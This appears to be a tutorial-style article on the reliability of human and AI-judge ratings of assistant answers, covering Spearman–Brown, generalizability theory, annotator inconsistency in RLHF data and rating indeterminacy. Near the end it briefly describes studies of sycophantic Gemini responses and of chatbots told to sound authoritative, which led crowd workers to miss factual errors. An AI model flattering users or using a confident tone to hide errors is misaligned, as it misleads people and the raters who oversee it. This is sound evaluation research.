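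Ratings with an ICC of 0.74 are this poor at identifying the better response to a prompt because the ICC covers differences among all 200 responses, including differences between prompts. If both responses to an easy prompt score about 85 and both responses to a hard one score about 60, the ICC rises, even though these scores don't show which response to either prompt is better. A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant needs to know the reliability of the difference between their scores, which can be much lower.

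### How many raters are enough

Averaging over k raters leaves the variance due to the responses unchanged and divides the error variance by k. If one rater has a reliability of ρ, the average of k raters therefore has a reliability of

k·ρ / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. For nine readers with ρ = 0.24, it gives 2.16 / 2.92, or 0.74, the same as the observed figure.

| Raters per response | Text (ρ = 0.24) | Audio (ρ = 0.31) |
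|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Broukhim and colleagues follow a common convention in which a reliability of 0.5 is moderate and 0.75 is good. It takes about three readers to reach 0.5 and nine or ten to reach 0.75. Going from one reader to three raises reliability by 0.25, while going from ten to twenty raises it by only 0.10. The developer would need 29 readers per response to reach 0.90.

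These numbers are uncertain because ρ is itself an estimate. The 95 per cent interval for one reader's reliability runs from 0.17 to 0.30, so reaching 0.75 could take anywhere from 7 to 15 readers. The formula also assumes that new raters resemble the old ones and make independent errors. If raters share a preference for long answers, adding more of them would not remove that bias.

Some responses need more raters than others. When an AI model's ratings of two responses were furthest apart, one person's rating gave the same winner as the full panel for 76 to 78 per cent of prompts. When the AI's ratings were closest, the figure was 49 to 52 per cent, no better than chance. Broukhim and colleagues suggest using two raters for clear cases and three for the rest. That would save money, but even three raters give a noisy score, as the table shows, so the policy is better suited to collecting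 large amounts of training data than to judging individual answers.

### Splitting the error by source

A single coefficient doesn't show where the error comes from. Generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory, divides the variance among several sources. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language models as raters, describes the central question as how far a score would generalize to other conditions the researcher considers equally acceptable. For the paperwork assistant's helpfulness labels, those conditions could be other annotators and occasions.

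| Source of variance | Example | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Some answers are more helpful | Nothing should, since this is the signal |
| Annotators | Some people are stricter | More annotators |
| Occasions | Everyone is harsher on a Friday | More occasions |
| Answers × annotators | One person values detail and another brevity | More annotators |
| Answers × occasions | Everyone judges tax answers differently in tax season | More occasions |
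| Annotators × occasions | One person is in a bad mood on Tuesday | More annotators or occasions |
| Everything else | Someone misreads one letter | More labels of any kind |

If every annotator labels every answer on the same occasions, the error in a ranking comes only from sources of variance that change the order of the answers, such as the answers × annotators interaction. For an absolute score, every source except the answers themselves counts as error.

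Broukhim and colleagues reported a breakdown of the variance in ratings for 30 of their text prompts. Differences between responses made up only 8 per cent of the variance, and differences in raters' general strictness made up 24 per cent. The other 67 per cent combines lasting differences in taste with passing noise. They could not separate the two because each person rated each response only once.

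Evaluators estimate the variance components in a pilot (a G study) and then use them to calculate how reliable other designs would be (a D study). *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) did this with 30 writers, four tasks (two of each type), and scores from two human and seven AI raters. Two people are a very small sample for estimating how much human raters vary in general, so a pilot should include more annotators than the final design needs for each answer.

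Suppose the developer runs a pilot and estimates a variance of 0.30 for answers, 0.15 for annotators' strictness and 0.75 for everything else. A single label then has a reliability of 0.30 / 1.20, or 0.25. The developer can afford 2,000 labels and is considering four plans.

| Plan | Standard error of the assistant's average | Reliability of one answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers, all labelled by the same 2 annotators | 0.28 | 0.40 |
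| 200 answers, all labelled by the same 10 annotators | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| 200 answers, 10 labels each, from 50 annotators | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| 2,000 answers, 1 label each, from 50 annotators | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The plan with two annotators gives the least precise average, even with 1,000 answers, because labeling more answers doesn't cancel out how strict those two people are. With 50 annotators, strictness matters much less. The developer should then spread its labels over many answers if it wants the assistant's average, or assign several annotators to each answer if it wants to know which answers are bad. If it is comparing two versions, it can also have the same people label both, so that their strictness cancels out.

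### Asking the same person again

Repeat judgements show how much of the error comes from people disagreeing with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, only one of which drew on stored personal information. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons in total without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0 per cent of the time. The figure was 73.9 per cent for the 46 comparisons in which they had first called a response "much" better, and 58.6 per cent for the 29 in which they had called it "slightly" better. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could easily be due to chance.

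The researchers therefore tested their preference-predicting model only on clear preferences, where it was right 72.8 per cent of the time. People repeated their own choices only 73.9 per cent of the time, but a model could score higher than that because both of a person's choices contain noise. Suppose each choice reflects a stable preference with probability q, and ignore ties. Two choices by the same person then match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.739 when q is about 0.85. Under these assumptions, a model that knew everyone's stable preferences could be right about 85 per cent of the time.

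Qiu and colleagues showed annotators some pairs of responses twice in the same round, the second time in reverse order and after at least 12 other items. Annotators gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and their two ratings never differed by more than one point. Yet different annotators agreed only weakly about meaning. They seem to have had fairly stable but different ideas of what makes two responses similar. If so, asking more people would help more than asking the same people twice. However, some annotators may have remembered their first rating, since the gap was short.

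A longer gap produced less consistency in Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*. Two annotators re-rated the subjectivity of 250 Estonian texts, on a scale from 0 to 100, four months after first rating them. Their new scores correlated with their own earlier scores at 0.58 and 0.42, but the two annotators' new scores correlated with each other at 0.68.

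The researchers had chosen 220 of these texts because the original annotators disagreed sharply about them. Selecting texts this way picks out those that someone happened to rate unusually high or low that day, and a second rating will tend to be less extreme. The same two people's ratings had correlated at 0.63 across all 1,000 texts in the dataset, so their later agreement was roughly back to its usual level. An evaluator who sends only disputed labels back to annotators should expect agreement to improve even if the annotators have learned nothing.

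One annotator also described an occasion effect. After several subjective texts in a row, the annotator felt inclined to look for signs of objectivity in the next one. Showing each annotator the texts in a different random order would stop such effects from consistently favoring the same texts.

### When the outputs barely differ

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, asked two experts to rate 21 AI-generated analyses on predicting how lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Some of the AI systems had access to a package of research instructions and tools from the researchers' own company. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for overall quality, rated from 1 to 7, was −0.15 for a single expert's ratings and −0.36 for the average of both experts' ratings.

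A share of variance can't be negative, but an estimate of it from a small sample can be. The estimate subtracts the variation that rater noise alone should produce from the variation in the outputs' average scores. A negative result means that the study detected no reliable differences between outputs. The outputs' average scores had a standard deviation of only about half a point, so the experts' average disagreement of 0.67 points was large by comparison. The same disagreement would have been impressively small if the outputs had ranged from terrible to excellent.

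Outputs with the package scored 5.50 on average, and those without it 5.11. Yao and colleagues stress that this difference of 0.39 is smaller than the typical gap between the experts' ratings. That comparison is somewhat biased against the package, because the gap is between single ratings and the 0.39 is between averages of many. The 95 per cent interval for the difference, from −0.04 to 0.90, is a better guide. It includes both no benefit and a large one, so the study doesn't establish whether the package helps.

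Raters can also cause this problem by failing to distinguish outputs that do differ. In a follow-up by Broukhim and colleagues, 22 people heard the earlier conversation read in a single voice before rating the responses, and the ICC for one rater fell to 0.03. Ten of them kept nearly all their ratings within a narrow band. Their ratings contained little information about which response was better, even though they didn't contradict one another more than usual.

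A reliability estimate therefore applies to ratings of particular outputs and may not hold for others. The readers' ICC was 0.24 on all 100 prompts, but 0.15 on one subset of 30 and below 0.09 on another. A team that tested its annotators on a mixture of excellent and absurd letters should test them again before having them compare two good assistants.

### From single answers to whole models

Ratings that are too noisy to judge one response can still be useful for comparing models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 151 people rate 300 responses, with about three ratings for each response. He then estimated the reliability of each model's average rating, which drew on a median of 37 ratings. He randomly split each model's ratings in half, correlated the halves' averages across the 25 models, and applied the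 Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 because each half had fewer ratings than the full set.

| Quality | Reliability of a response's average | Reliability of a model's average |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The models' average ratings also correlated with scores from a panel of AI judges (0.51 on average across the five qualities), so they could not have been pure noise. But reliability fell for verbosity, possibly because how wordy a response seemed depended more on the prompt than on the model. Averaging removes real differences between responses along with the noise, so the averages are useful only if the models themselves differ.

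### How unreliable ratings hide relationships

When two measures are both noisy, the errors in each weaken the correlation between them:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose the assistant's true helpfulness correlates at 0.6 with the time it actually saves. If the helpfulness labels have a reliability of 0.74 and users' reports of time saved have a reliability of 0.50, the developer will observe a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.74 × 0.50), or about 0.36. The developer might wrongly conclude that helpful answers save people little time.

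In theory, dividing the observed correlation by the same square root reverses the effect. Contreras used this correction to test whether low reliability could explain why the models' descriptions of themselves hardly matched human ratings of their behavior. The correlation for verbosity rose from 0.40 to 0.71. For guardedness, it went from −0.14 to −0.18, so low reliability did not explain the lack of a positive relationship there.

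The correction magnifies sampling error along with the correlation. Before correction, the interval for verbosity ran from −0.18 to 0.70, so 0.71 is a rough guess. The formula also assumes that errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a user fills in both forms in a good mood, the mood can raise the correlation, and the correction will exaggerate it further. The developer should report the uncorrected figure too.

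### Why agreement is not enough

The same study shows that models' descriptions of themselves can be consistent but mostly fail to match the behavior people observe. The models answered 300 questions about themselves 30 times each, and the resulting scales had Cronbach's alphas of at least 0.93. Yet the models' scores on these scales had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behavior.

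Human annotators, too, can be consistent about the wrong thing. The developer could raise agreement on helpfulness almost to 1 by telling annotators to give a 5 to every answer with a numbered list and a 1 to every other answer. New annotators would easily reproduce the labels, and so would the original annotators four months later, even though a numbered list of wrong deadlines would get a 5.

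## Deciding what disagreement between raters means

Disagreement is as hard to interpret as agreement. Suppose a user asks the paperwork assistant whether she has to tell her home insurer that she has taken in a lodger. The assistant advises her to check the policy and mention the lodger when she renews. Five annotators label this answer 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1 for helpfulness. One of them may have stopped reading halfway. They may also have imagined different policies, had different ideas of helpfulness, or disagreed about how open people should be with insurers. The average is 3.4 whichever explanation is right, but the developer should respond differently to each.

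### Five causes and how to tell them apart

| Cause | Example | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | An annotator misses a wrong deadline in the last paragraph | The same person also gets easy, clear-cut items wrong | Discard that person's labels |
| Ambiguous item | The user wrote "they refused again", which could mean the claim or the appeal | Labels converge when annotators see the missing facts | Rewrite the item |
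| Different readings of the criterion | One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting | Labels converge when everyone answers the same narrower question | Redefine the criterion |
| Different values | Annotators disagree about advising a user to leave a small fault out of a claim | People repeat their own labels later, and the split survives clearer wording | Report results by group |
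| No opinion | The user writes "Thanks" and the assistant replies "You're welcome" | Many people change their label on a second look, or choose "no preference" if they can | Drop the item |

An ambiguous item is easy to confuse with a vague criterion. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls a task ambiguous if it lacks the context needed to work out what the speaker meant, and vague if it depends on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Showing annotators the lodger clause in the user's policy would remove an ambiguity, but they could still disagree about whether "check your policy" counts as help.

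Careless annotators and annotators with no opinion both tend to change their labels when they see an item again. The developer can tell them apart by checking which items' labels change. A careless annotator changes labels on all kinds of items, including easy ones. If many otherwise consistent annotators change their labels on the same item, such as an exchange of pleasantries, the item is causing the changes.

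Annotators usually stick to their labels whether they disagree because they read the criterion differently or because they have different values. To tell these cases apart, the developer can split the question. It might ask whether the lodger answer is accurate, whether it gives the user a next step, and whether it is acceptable to wait until renewal before telling the insurer. Annotators who agree on the first two questions and split on the third probably disagree about values. If whole groups of annotators read the criterion differently, the labels lack measurement invariance, and a gap between the groups' averages may not reflect their values at all.

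Reporting ratings by group makes sense only if raters disagree along group lines. If landlords and tenants rate a letter differently, separate averages show that difference. If tenants disagree among themselves as much as the whole panel does, the developer should instead publish the share of annotators who gave each label.

### When there may be no preference to measure

Many developers train language models on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers have put great effort into combining these ratings but too little into checking whether they are preferences at all.

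Their argument draws on sixty years of survey research. Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers to some of them correlated only weakly. Many respondents seemed to answer without having an opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later work by Paul Slovic and others found that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people choose differently when told of a 90 per cent survival rate than when told of a 10 per cent mortality rate.

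Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four categories:

| Category | What the annotator is doing | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without any preference, because the task requires an answer | Exclude the response or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Weighing real considerations, but differently from one occasion to the next | Ask more carefully, and interpret with caution |
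| Measurement artifact | Misreading the item, the task or the scale | Fix the instrument or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | Reporting a real attitude, which may still be unsettled | Use it, and represent differences between people |

Constructed preferences are the hardest of these to deal with because they contain some information. Someone who picks answer A over answer B 75 per cent of the time has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be defensible. They object when the choice depends on something a model should not learn, such as which answer appeared first.

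An interview about how an annotator understood the criterion may reveal that she always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", which repeating questions will not show.

### Repeated messages in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues checked how often people contradicted themselves in PRISM, the dataset in which 1,500 people rated chatbots' replies to their own messages. PRISM had no planned repeats, but some participants sent the same message more than once. In 136 of the 683 pairs of similar messages from the same person, the ratings were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale.

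The messages were identical in 135 of these 136 pairs, but the replies were identical in only 65. So in about half of the supposed inconsistencies, the participant had rated two different replies and may have thought one was better.

The same problem probably explains a more alarming figure. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4 per cent of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, described in an appendix. PRISM showed people replies from up to four models to each opening message. Four replies make six pairs, so its 8,011 conversations could produce about 48,000 such pairs. If the pool came from these, most of the "conflicts" are people preferring one model's reply to another's, which is what the study asked them to judge.

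The best evidence is a set of 44 pairs of ratings in which the message, the reply and the model were the same. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's message, so they probably hadn't read it on one of those occasions.

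Forty-four pairs is very few for a dataset with 68,371 ratings, and many are trivial. Eighteen involved greetings, thanks and similar formulas, eight involved factual questions, and only four involved contested values, although judgements of value are the paper's main concern. The researchers selected the pairs because the ratings differed, so the 57 per cent classified as non-attitudes is a share of the inconsistent cases and does not show how common non-attitudes are.

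The classification is also partly circular. The researchers identified non-attitudes by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about each exchange, so it is not surprising that all 18 greetings and similar exchanges ended up in that category. Another possible explanation for the greeting's erratic ratings is that people rated opening replies alongside other models' replies. A plain "Hi there!" might get 100 next to three broken replies and 10 next to three warmer ones.

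### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a 2026 dataset, to test the effect of wording. In it, 100 annotators rated how harmful requests to an AI were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so the researchers looked for similar requests and found seven pairs.

They judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. For these pairs, 16.7 per cent of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same annotator gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

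This shows an unstable preference only if the two requests are equivalent, and one researcher decided that they were. Maximizing power output could sound like ordinary engineering to someone without nuclear training, and that version did get a lower average rating (64.7 against 79.6). Such an annotator may have a firm view about sabotage but fail to recognize it in technical language, in which case the remedy would be to use an annotator who understands reactors.

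Another of the "equivalent" pairs consists of two different questions about Goldman Sachs, one about the degrees its senior executives usually hold and the other about where its chief executive studied. Both are harmless, and only 5 per cent of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. Only the remaining two pairs really test rewording, and 22 and 24 per cent of annotators left large gaps between their ratings on those.

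In the other four pairs, the researchers expected one request to get a higher harm rating. In 7.9 per cent of cases, annotators rated that request more than 15 points lower than the other. One annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues think no coherent set of values could produce those ratings, though they concede that the person may have confused the scale. Their expectation is less convincing for a pair about self-injury, where they expected a lower rating for the request that included a promise to use the information for safety. An annotator could reasonably treat that promise as a pretext and rate the request as more harmful.

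The PluriHarms results are good evidence that wording strongly affects some people's harm ratings, but weak evidence about how many of those people have no opinion.

### Removing the inconsistent annotators

The paper's most striking result concerns what happens to the labels when inconsistent annotators are left out. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the themes on which all three models agreed. For each annotator and theme, they then calculated

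inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same person's ratings

A value near 1 means the person's ratings within a theme vary as much as their ratings of random requests. The researchers split the annotators at the median into a more consistent and a less consistent half. They repeatedly drew panels of five and called a request harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that removing the less consistent half changed this majority label for 18.6 per cent of requests. The more consistent half also rated requests 13.19 points more harmful on average.

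The paper's abstract describes those 13 points as the effect of filtering, but they are the gap between the two halves. If both halves contributed equally, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only half that, about 6.6 points. An appendix reports that 17 labels flipped when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but it doesn't explain how the 18.6 per cent follows from these counts. Some labels would flip with any change of panel, because requests rated near 50 can easily fall on either side. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would have shown how many.

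A deeper problem is that this measure of inconsistency compares a person's ratings of different requests, which may deserve different ratings, so it does not test whether anyone changed their mind. Suppose five requests concern animals, ranging from a vet's question about sedatives to a demand for a torture story. One annotator rates them 85, 90, 90, 95 and 100, and another rates them 5, 20, 50, 90 and 100. Both give scores near zero to five requests about household budgets. The first annotator's ratio is close to 0, which makes her look highly consistent. The second annotator's ratio is about 1, no better than random, although he may have thought harder about each request.

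Filtering by this measure could therefore remove people with real but complex views and keep those who react to the topic. It would also tend to keep strict people, since the first annotator's ratings are both higher and more uniform. This might explain part of the strong negative correlation (−0.65) that Ghafouri and colleagues found between inconsistency and average harm rating. They interpret the correlation as a bias towards permissiveness among inconsistent annotators.

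So the choice of annotators strongly affects harm labels, but nothing here shows that the filtered labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether training on them would improve a model. They also found that age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting for those traits.

Their practical advice is sounder than their filter, because it relies on planned repeats. They suggest showing annotators 5 to 8 per cent of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. An annotator who labels 300 of the paperwork assistant's answers would see 15 to 24 of them again. But 20 repeats give only a rough measure. Someone who gives the same label 80 per cent of the time in the long run could easily score 65 or 95 per cent on one set of 20. The developer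 can use the repeats to identify people who answer almost at random, but should not use them to rank the others.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

Clearer items and criteria reduce disagreement but often don't eliminate it. A careful annotator who is asked whether a comment is toxic may decide that both Yes and No are defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). Most evaluations use forced choice, which hides the indeterminacy by making annotators select one option. The alternative is a response set, in which annotators select every option they consider reasonable.

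Forced choice can make opinion appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose 40 per cent of annotators find only Yes reasonable, 20 per cent find only No reasonable, and 40 per cent find both reasonable. If people in the last group pick Yes a quarter of the time, 50 per cent of all annotators say Yes. If they pick Yes nine times in ten, the total is 76 per cent. A slight change in the instructions, such as adding "if in doubt, flag it", might cause this difference. If annotators instead give response sets, selecting every answer they find reasonable, 80 per cent include Yes and 60 per cent include No in both cases.

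An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, gives a formula for how observed ratings arise:

O = F × E × θ

Here θ is the share of annotators who would arrive at each response set if they were careful. E and F are tables of probabilities: E describes the annotators' mistakes, and F describes how they pick one option when they have to. O is the share who choose each option.

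In the example, θ is 40 per cent of people accepting only Yes, 20 per cent only No and 40 per cent both. Suppose a tenth of those who would accept both overlook the case for Yes, and so accept only No. The observed response sets are then 40, 24 and 36 per cent. If people who still accept both pick Yes a quarter of the time, 49 per cent of annotators choose Yes and 51 per cent choose No. The majority label is now No, although without the oversight twice as many people would accept only Yes as would accept only No.

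O alone is not enough to recover θ. An even split between Yes and No could come from the example above, where many annotators are undecided, or from a polarized population in which half accept only Yes and half accept only No. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if annotators make no mistakes, one can recover θ from forced choices only if there is an option for every possible response set. For a Yes-or-No question, the developer could add "Both are reasonable" and tell annotators to choose it whenever it applies.

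For simplicity, the model assumes that all annotators have the same error rates and the same habits when forced to choose. In practice, a cautious annotator might flag every doubtful comment while a relaxed one flags none.

### Choosing an automated judge

Guerdan and colleagues developed this model for automated judges, language models that rate outputs in place of people. Evaluators usually choose a judge by checking how often it agrees with human labels. This works badly when the judge and the people resolve doubtful cases differently, as in this extension of the example:

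| | Only Yes | Only No | Both | Choose Yes if forced | Include Yes in response set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 40% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Judge A | 40% | 20% | 40% | 76% | 80% |
| Judge B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Judge A assesses the options exactly as the human raters do, but it tends to pick Yes when forced to choose one. Judge B never identifies both answers as reasonable. A comparison of forced choices would favor Judge B.

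The earlier version of the paper tested this on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with human toxicity ratings. Five language models, all now old, acted as judges. Each judge was scored on how often it would agree with the human panel on whether to block a comment. The standard method chose a judge that did 34 per cent worse than the one the alternative chose.

That figure depends on an assumption, because the human ratings were forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to guess how many people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When they set this share between 0 and 20 per cent, the standard method chose the best judge. At 30 per cent, the judge it chose matched human decisions on 55 per cent of comments, about a third fewer than the 84 per cent matched by the best judge. The gap was larger at 40 per cent. The standard method can therefore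 fail badly if enough people are undecided, but the study does not establish whether enough people were undecided about these comments.

The published version covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, and in the worst case the standard method's choice was 31 per cent worse. The range of tasks makes it less likely that the problem is limited to one dataset.

In simulations for the earlier version, increasing the number of human ratings per item from one to three improved the selection of judges more than anything else the researchers varied, including forced choice. Adding an option for "both" made one rating about as useful as three. Annotators' mistakes had less effect on which judge came first, because they lowered every judge's agreement with the human labels, but these mistakes distorted estimates of how common toxic comments were.

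Response sets can be used alongside an existing procedure. In the notes that accompany the code for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the researchers estimate that about 100 items rated with both forced choice and response sets are enough to reconstruct the missing information reasonably well. They expect response sets to be no harder than forced choice for simple questions, but possibly slower when there are many options. The developer of the paperwork assistant could collect both kinds of rating on 100 letters before deciding whether its other labels need response sets too.

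### One gold label or all of them

A gold label is the single answer that evaluators treat as correct for an item, usually the majority vote or the average. The main argument against gold labels is that they discard information. Votes of 51 to 49 and 99 to 1 both become "Yes", and a model that answers "No" gets the same penalty in both cases. A minority's view disappears even if its members are the people an answer could harm. The label is also often less certain than it looks. If 60 per cent of all possible annotators would say Yes, nearly a third of randomly chosen panels of five will have a No majority.

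Defenders of a single answer also have good arguments. Some questions have a correct answer, and if 30 per cent of annotators get an appeal deadline wrong, their labels aren't a point of view the assistant should respect. A product also has to settle on an action, such as sending a letter or blocking a comment. A distribution of labels includes careless answers and non-attitudes along with real differences, so publishing it can make noise look like diversity. A panel of five is also too small to measure the distribution precisely. If the labels came from forced choices, even a very large panel wouldn't show how many people found both answers reasonable.

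The developer should keep every individual label in any case, since one can calculate a majority from the labels but can't recover the labels from a majority. Settling on one answer is right for facts that an expert can check. For matters of judgement, the distribution is the better record once the developer has dealt with careless annotators and faulty items, and a rule for turning it into a decision can come later. That rule is a policy choice. A homework assistant for children might block a comment that a fifth of annotators find toxic, while a tool for professional moderators might show it. (Statistical models of annotator error can also estimate the most likely answer, but most of them assume that there is one.)

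A gold label can also make an automated judge look more trustworthy than the human ratings behind it. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy, in 8,830 responses from Google's Gemini models. The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the eight models tested. Five people rated 73 of the responses, about three people per response. The judge agreed well with the human consensus (kappa = 0.78), but the people agreed much less with one another.

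These results can both be true. Suppose each item has two possible answers, each correct for half the items, and each person independently gives the right one 70 per cent of the time. Two people then agree on 58 per cent of items, for a kappa of 0.16. The majority of three people is right 78 per cent of the time, so a judge that is always right has a kappa of 0.57 with the majority.

But the same numbers would appear if nobody made mistakes. Suppose that on each item 70 per cent of people sincerely hold one view and 30 per cent hold the other, and that the judge always gives the majority view. Its kappa with panels of three would again be 0.57, but its answers would now leave out a stable minority's view. Only further evidence, such as repeated ratings from the same people, could distinguish the two cases.

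Keough treats the human ratings as a consistency check, not as independent ground truth, because he was one of the five raters and three were family members. He also chose responses on which the judge's repeated votes differed widely, so people may have agreed more on ordinary ones. The kappa was 0.78, but within generations of Gemini models, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones ranged from 0.08 to 0.37.

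## Finding what else the ratings respond to

Reliability coefficients can't reveal a habit that most annotators share, such as favoring long letters or believing a deadline because the letter states it firmly. To find such habits, the developer of the paperwork assistant has to look at how the labels change when the answers change.

### Three tests for irrelevant influences

| Test | Example | Main weakness |
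|---|---|---|
| Vary one feature and keep the quality the same | Show some annotators a confident version of a letter and others a cautious one | The rewrite may change the content too |
| Regress the ratings on measured features | Estimate how much higher the labels are for each extra hundred words | Longer answers may really be better |
| Plant items with a known correct rating | Add letters with a wrong deadline | Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones |

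Varying one feature gives the best evidence that it affects ratings, but changing only that feature is hard. A language model told to make a letter sound more confident might also drop a warning that the user needed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a paper on models that predict people's preferences, includes rewriting prompts that guard against one such side effect, a change in length. One prompt makes an answer vaguer by touching briefly on many topics. Another makes it more concrete but keeps it about as long as the vague version, so length can't explain a preference between the two.

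Regression avoids the cost of collecting new labels by using ones the developer already has. It estimates how ratings vary with one measured feature of the answers when the other measured features are held constant. It can't account for anything the developer didn't measure, such as how complete each answer is.

Planted items can test whether a whole rating method works. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had a language model write legal documents at three levels of quality, by asking for excellent, good or intermediate depth, precision and judgement. Fifty-one lawyers then either compared two documents or scored them against detailed checklists written by legal experts. In comparisons, they preferred the document from the higher level 66.9 per cent of the time. With checklists, they scored it higher only 54.2 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, which is little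 better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The intended order is open to dispute, because an AI judge preferred the "excellent" document to the "good" one in only 69 of 100 pairs. The better documents also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues therefore had lawyers judge 300 more comparisons in which the weaker document had been regenerated to reverse which of the two was longer.

Suppose lawyers choose the better document 67 per cent of the time when it is longer and 45 per cent when it is shorter. If being longer helps it as much as being shorter hurts it, they would choose it 56 per cent of the time when the lengths were equal. Length would then account for 11 of the 17 points between 67 per cent and chance. Yang and colleagues made the same assumption and put the actual share at about 66 per cent. They add that a preference for length need not be a bias, since good legal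 work often needs room for edge cases. The longer version of the weaker document may also have been better than the shorter one.

### Ten kinds of error

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, used all three tests on chatbot answers, and theirs is still the best-known early demonstration of the problem. They had crowd workers check 900 texts, which were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, for ten types of error:

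| Error | What is wrong with the answer |
|---|---|
| Harmful | It is unsafe or likely to offend |
| Fluency | It contains mistakes of grammar or spelling |
| Scope | It acts like a person or offers something a chatbot cannot do |
| Repetition | It repeats itself |
| Refusal | It turns down a reasonable request |
| Formatting | It ignores the requested format or length |
| Relevance | It goes off topic |
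| Factuality | It states something false |
| Inconsistency | It misrepresents information in the request |
| Contradiction | It contradicts itself |

Other crowd workers rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they considered important. Using separate groups was wise because the error checklist influenced what people valued. When they checked for errors first, their overall scores correlated more strongly with nearly every type of error.

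The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals had the largest effect, and factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller ones. Four types, including harmful answers, had no estimated effect, but they were so rare that this is only weak evidence that people don't mind them.

The small weight on factual errors could mean that people cared little about them or didn't notice them. It could also be partly a statistical artifact, because the regression relied on crowd workers' records of which texts contained errors, and those workers agreed less about factual errors than about any other type. Even if the people who rated the texts had lowered their ratings sharply for every false statement, unreliable records of which texts contained false statements would have made the effect look small.

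### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues next gave the chatbots hidden instructions about tone. They used one instruction to make the answers cautious, defensive and uncertain, and another to make them authoritative and persuasive. They used two more to request simple or complex language. Crowd workers checked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

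| Instruction about tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

In cautious answers, crowd workers reported factual errors more than half as often as the researchers did. This ratio fell to about a fifth in ordinary answers and less than a tenth in assertive ones. The pattern was similar for inconsistencies with the request. Complex language had no clear effect on how many factual errors crowd workers reported.

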